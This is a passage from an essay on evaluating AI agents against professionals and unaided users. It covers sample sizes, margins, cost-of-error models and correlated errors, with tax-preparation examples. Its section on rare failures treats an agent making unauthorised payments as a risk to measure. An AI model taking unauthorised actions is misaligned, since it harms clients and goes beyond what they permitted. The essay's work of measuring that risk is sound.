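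The human arms are expensive, but the evaluator can save money by running the agent on more cases. With 5,000 agent cases, the 5-point test needs only about 560 professional cases instead of 1,005. At $200 each, that would save almost $90,000. Giving every arm the same cases could save more if cases that are hard for people are also hard for AI. In *AppSci-Bench*, human and AI scores had a correlation of about 0.81 across tasks, but with only seven tasks.

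Running the agent repeatedly on a few tasks does not replace testing it on more tasks. *Stateful CARS* (2026) reports 90 paired runs comparing two methods on 15 customer-service tasks. The average difference was zero, but the 95 percent interval ran from −8.9 to +10.0 points, too wide to show that the methods differed by less than 10 points. Two batches with the same model and settings gave differences of −13.3 and +13.3 points. The paper concludes that a proper test would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

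This problem also arises, in a milder form, when each professional handles several cases, because one careless person can produce many of the errors. If each handles five cases and the correlation between outcomes for the same professional is 0.1, the professional arm needs 1.4 times as many cases, or about 1,400 instead of 1,005.

### Choosing the margin

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice and requires researchers to set it before they see the data. Otherwise, a company whose agent was 6 points worse could claim afterward that a difference of 8 points was acceptable.

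The margin should also be smaller than the professional's advantage over the user. When the FDA evaluated reteplase, a drug for heart attacks, it estimated that the established treatment reduced the death rate by at least 2.1 percentage points. It required evidence that reteplase kept at least half of that benefit, which set the margin at 1.05 points. If users fail in 20 percent of cases and professionals in 10 percent, the same reasoning gives a margin of 5 points. With a margin of 10 points, an agent that did barely better than unaided users could pass.

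An agent can pass the test and still be worse than the professional. In a trial with 5,000 cases per arm, if professionals failed 20 percent of the time and the agent failed 22 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would be about 0.4 to 3.6 points. The agent would pass a test that allows a 5-point difference, but it would also be demonstrably worse because the whole interval is above zero. Whether the higher failure rate is acceptable depends on the agent's price.

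Doria and colleagues ran a non-inferiority test on their code-analysis tasks. Graders checked each report for seven points of understanding, and the test allowed a margin of one point. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both programs, with only five runs on each. A one-point margin is generous on a seven-point scale, and the one-sided 5 percent significance level is easier to pass than the FDA's 2.5 percent. The result is good evidence about those two programs but can't be extended to reverse engineering in general.

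### Rare unauthorised actions

Even 1,000 cases are too few to measure rare but serious failures, such as an unauthorised payment. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the common "rule of three" for side effects that a medical trial did not observe. If an event never happens in n cases, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/n. An agent that takes no unauthorised action in 300 tasks could therefore still have a true rate near 1 percent. At that rate, it would take about 10,000 unauthorised actions in a million tasks. To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, the evaluator would need about 3,000 tasks with no unauthorised action.

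The rule also assumes that the evaluator would have noticed every unauthorised action. If the evaluator's checks catch only half of these actions, the true rate could be almost 2 percent even when the checks find none in 300 tasks.

### From failure rates to costs

A client also needs to know what each option costs, including the cost of mistakes:

expected cost = fee and time + error rate × loss per error × share of the loss not recovered

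In an invented example, a user who does the task alone spends time worth $150 and makes a serious error 20 percent of the time. A professional charges $200, makes a serious error 10 percent of the time, and repays half the loss through a refund or insurance. The AI agent costs $10 and makes a serious error 15 percent of the time, but its user recovers none of the loss.

| | Loss of $1,000 per error | Loss of $1,900 per error | Loss of $5,000 per error |
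|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | $350 | $530 | $1,150 |
| Professional | $250 | $295 | $450 |
| AI agent | $160 | $295 | $760 |

The agent is the cheapest option when an error costs less than $1,900, and the professional is cheapest above that. In this example, the agent is always cheaper than the user working alone, because it costs less to use and makes fewer errors. It could also compete with the professional on tasks where errors are expensive if the company behind it paid for more of its mistakes. When an error costs $5,000, the agent would match the professional on cost if its users recovered about 41 percent of the loss.

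The break-even point is only as precise as the measured error rates. If a trial estimated the agent's 15 percent error rate from 1,000 cases, the 95 percent interval would be about 12.8 to 17.2 percent, and the break-even point would be between roughly $1,560 and $2,440. With 100 cases, the break-even range would be about $1,100 to $6,300. These ranges treat the professional's error rate as known exactly, so the true uncertainty is greater.

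*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) similarly compares models with human experts, by the expected cost of getting one correct answer. It sets an expert's cost at roughly the price of their labor, which in effect assumes that experts almost always succeed. That assumption would have been badly wrong for the tax preparers GAO visited, though it may be reasonable for a mathematician checking a sum.

### Which baseline should decide

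The most useful baseline for a client is what that client would do without the agent. For a tax return, this is often hiring a paid preparer, and for a restaurant booking, it is usually phoning the restaurant. Evaluators can identify the baseline by asking participants, before assigning them to a study arm, how they last handled the task.

A test should include both a user-alone arm and a professional arm. Many people can't afford a professional, so the relevant comparison for them is doing the task alone, but other users would have hired one. Suppose that 70 percent of an agent's users would otherwise have done the task alone, with a 20 percent error rate, and 30 percent would have hired a professional, with a 10 percent error rate. Their combined error rate would have been 17 percent. An agent with a 15 percent error rate lowers that average but raises the rate by half for those who would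 have hired a professional, a harm that a single average would hide.

The mix can also change after the trial. If many people switch from a better $200 service to a $10 agent, they will make up a larger share of the agent's users. Some will switch sensibly, because the lower price is worth the extra risk to them. Others may not know about the extra risk, which is a reason to publish both comparisons.

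Another objection is that ordinary professionals are too low a standard. An agent that got 5 of GAO's 19 returns right would have beaten the preparers and still been wrong most of the time. British law sets a higher standard for self-driving cars, which must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, according to the UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that the law judges human drivers by the same standard. The government describes it as higher than the average driver meets, according to Wired-Gov's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026).

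A regulator deciding whether to license AI tax agents could reasonably require them to be as accurate as a careful, competent preparer. But clients can hire only the preparers available to them. If those preparers fail 40 percent of the time, a careful one would fail 5 percent of the time and the agent fails 15 percent of the time, banning the agent would leave many clients worse off. Evaluators can serve both the regulator and the client by reporting how often each arm of the test was right, as well as which did better.

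### Errors that many clients share

One model can repeat the same mistake for millions of people, which is the hardest objection to answer with an average error rate. Suppose a million clients each face a 1 percent chance of an error. If the errors are independent, the total will almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300. If they all come from a single fault that has a 1 percent chance of existing, the expected total is the same, but the actual total will be either zero or a million. A tax authority or an insurer could cope with independent errors much more easily.

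Using models from several companies only partly reduces this risk. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models' errors matched more often, even when the models came from different companies. A second agent from another company may therefore repeat the first agent's mistake.

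Human professionals also make the same errors as one another, partly because they use the same software. In 2013, a mistake on a form for education credits delayed refunds for about 600,000 customers of the tax-preparation chain H&R Block, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H&R Block error causing lengthy tax refund delays for customers* (2013). The IRS had previously accepted a blank answer as "no", but that year it required an explicit "no". Other preparers' customers had delays too. Some of the faulty returns came from preparers' offices and others from people using software at home, according to Taxgirl's *Hundreds of thousands of taxpayers thought to be impacted* (2013). People can also make the same mistake without sharing software, as when 12 of GAO's 19 preparers left out side income.

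A shared error can be easier to find and correct than thousands of separate ones. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make this argument about employers who all use one hiring algorithm, and it also applies to delegated tasks. Another part of their defence of such algorithms doesn't apply. They point out that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people are unemployed whichever algorithms employers use. Tax errors don't balance out in this way, because one taxpayer's wrong deduction doesn't give another taxpayer a right one.

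For example, the tax program TurboTax may have chosen the wrong type of deduction for about 12,000 Oregon taxpayers on their 2023 returns. Its maker, Intuit, contacted them and let them file corrected returns at no charge, according to the Oregon Department of Revenue's *Taxpayers affected by TurboTax error can file amended state return*. If 12,000 separate preparers had each made the mistake once, nobody could have contacted everyone affected.

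The correction still depended on someone outside the company. *Wyden Demands Intuit Help Oregonians* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2024) reports that the state told Intuit about the problem in early April, and that the company did not acknowledge it until a few days before the April 15 filing deadline. Wyden expected that many of those affected would never have found out on their own.

A trial of 1,000 random cases would almost certainly include some clients affected by a fault that hits 1 in 100. It would have less than a 10 percent chance of including anyone affected by a fault that hits 1 in 10,000. If the agent had 10 million users, that rarer fault would harm 1,000 people. Evaluators can improve their chances of catching rare faults by adding unusual cases and scoring them separately.

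Evaluators should also group errors by cause. Suppose the agent makes 150 errors in 1,000 cases, 100 of them from misreading one form, while professionals make 100 errors with no common cause. The agent is worse today, but correcting that one fault would cut its error rate from 15 to 5 percent, half the professionals' rate.

The 2013 fault appeared only after the IRS changed how it read the form, so a trial the year before could not have found it. An AI agent can also change whenever its company updates the model. Evaluators should keep a few hundred cases secret and rerun the agent on them after every update, updating the correct answers when the rules change.
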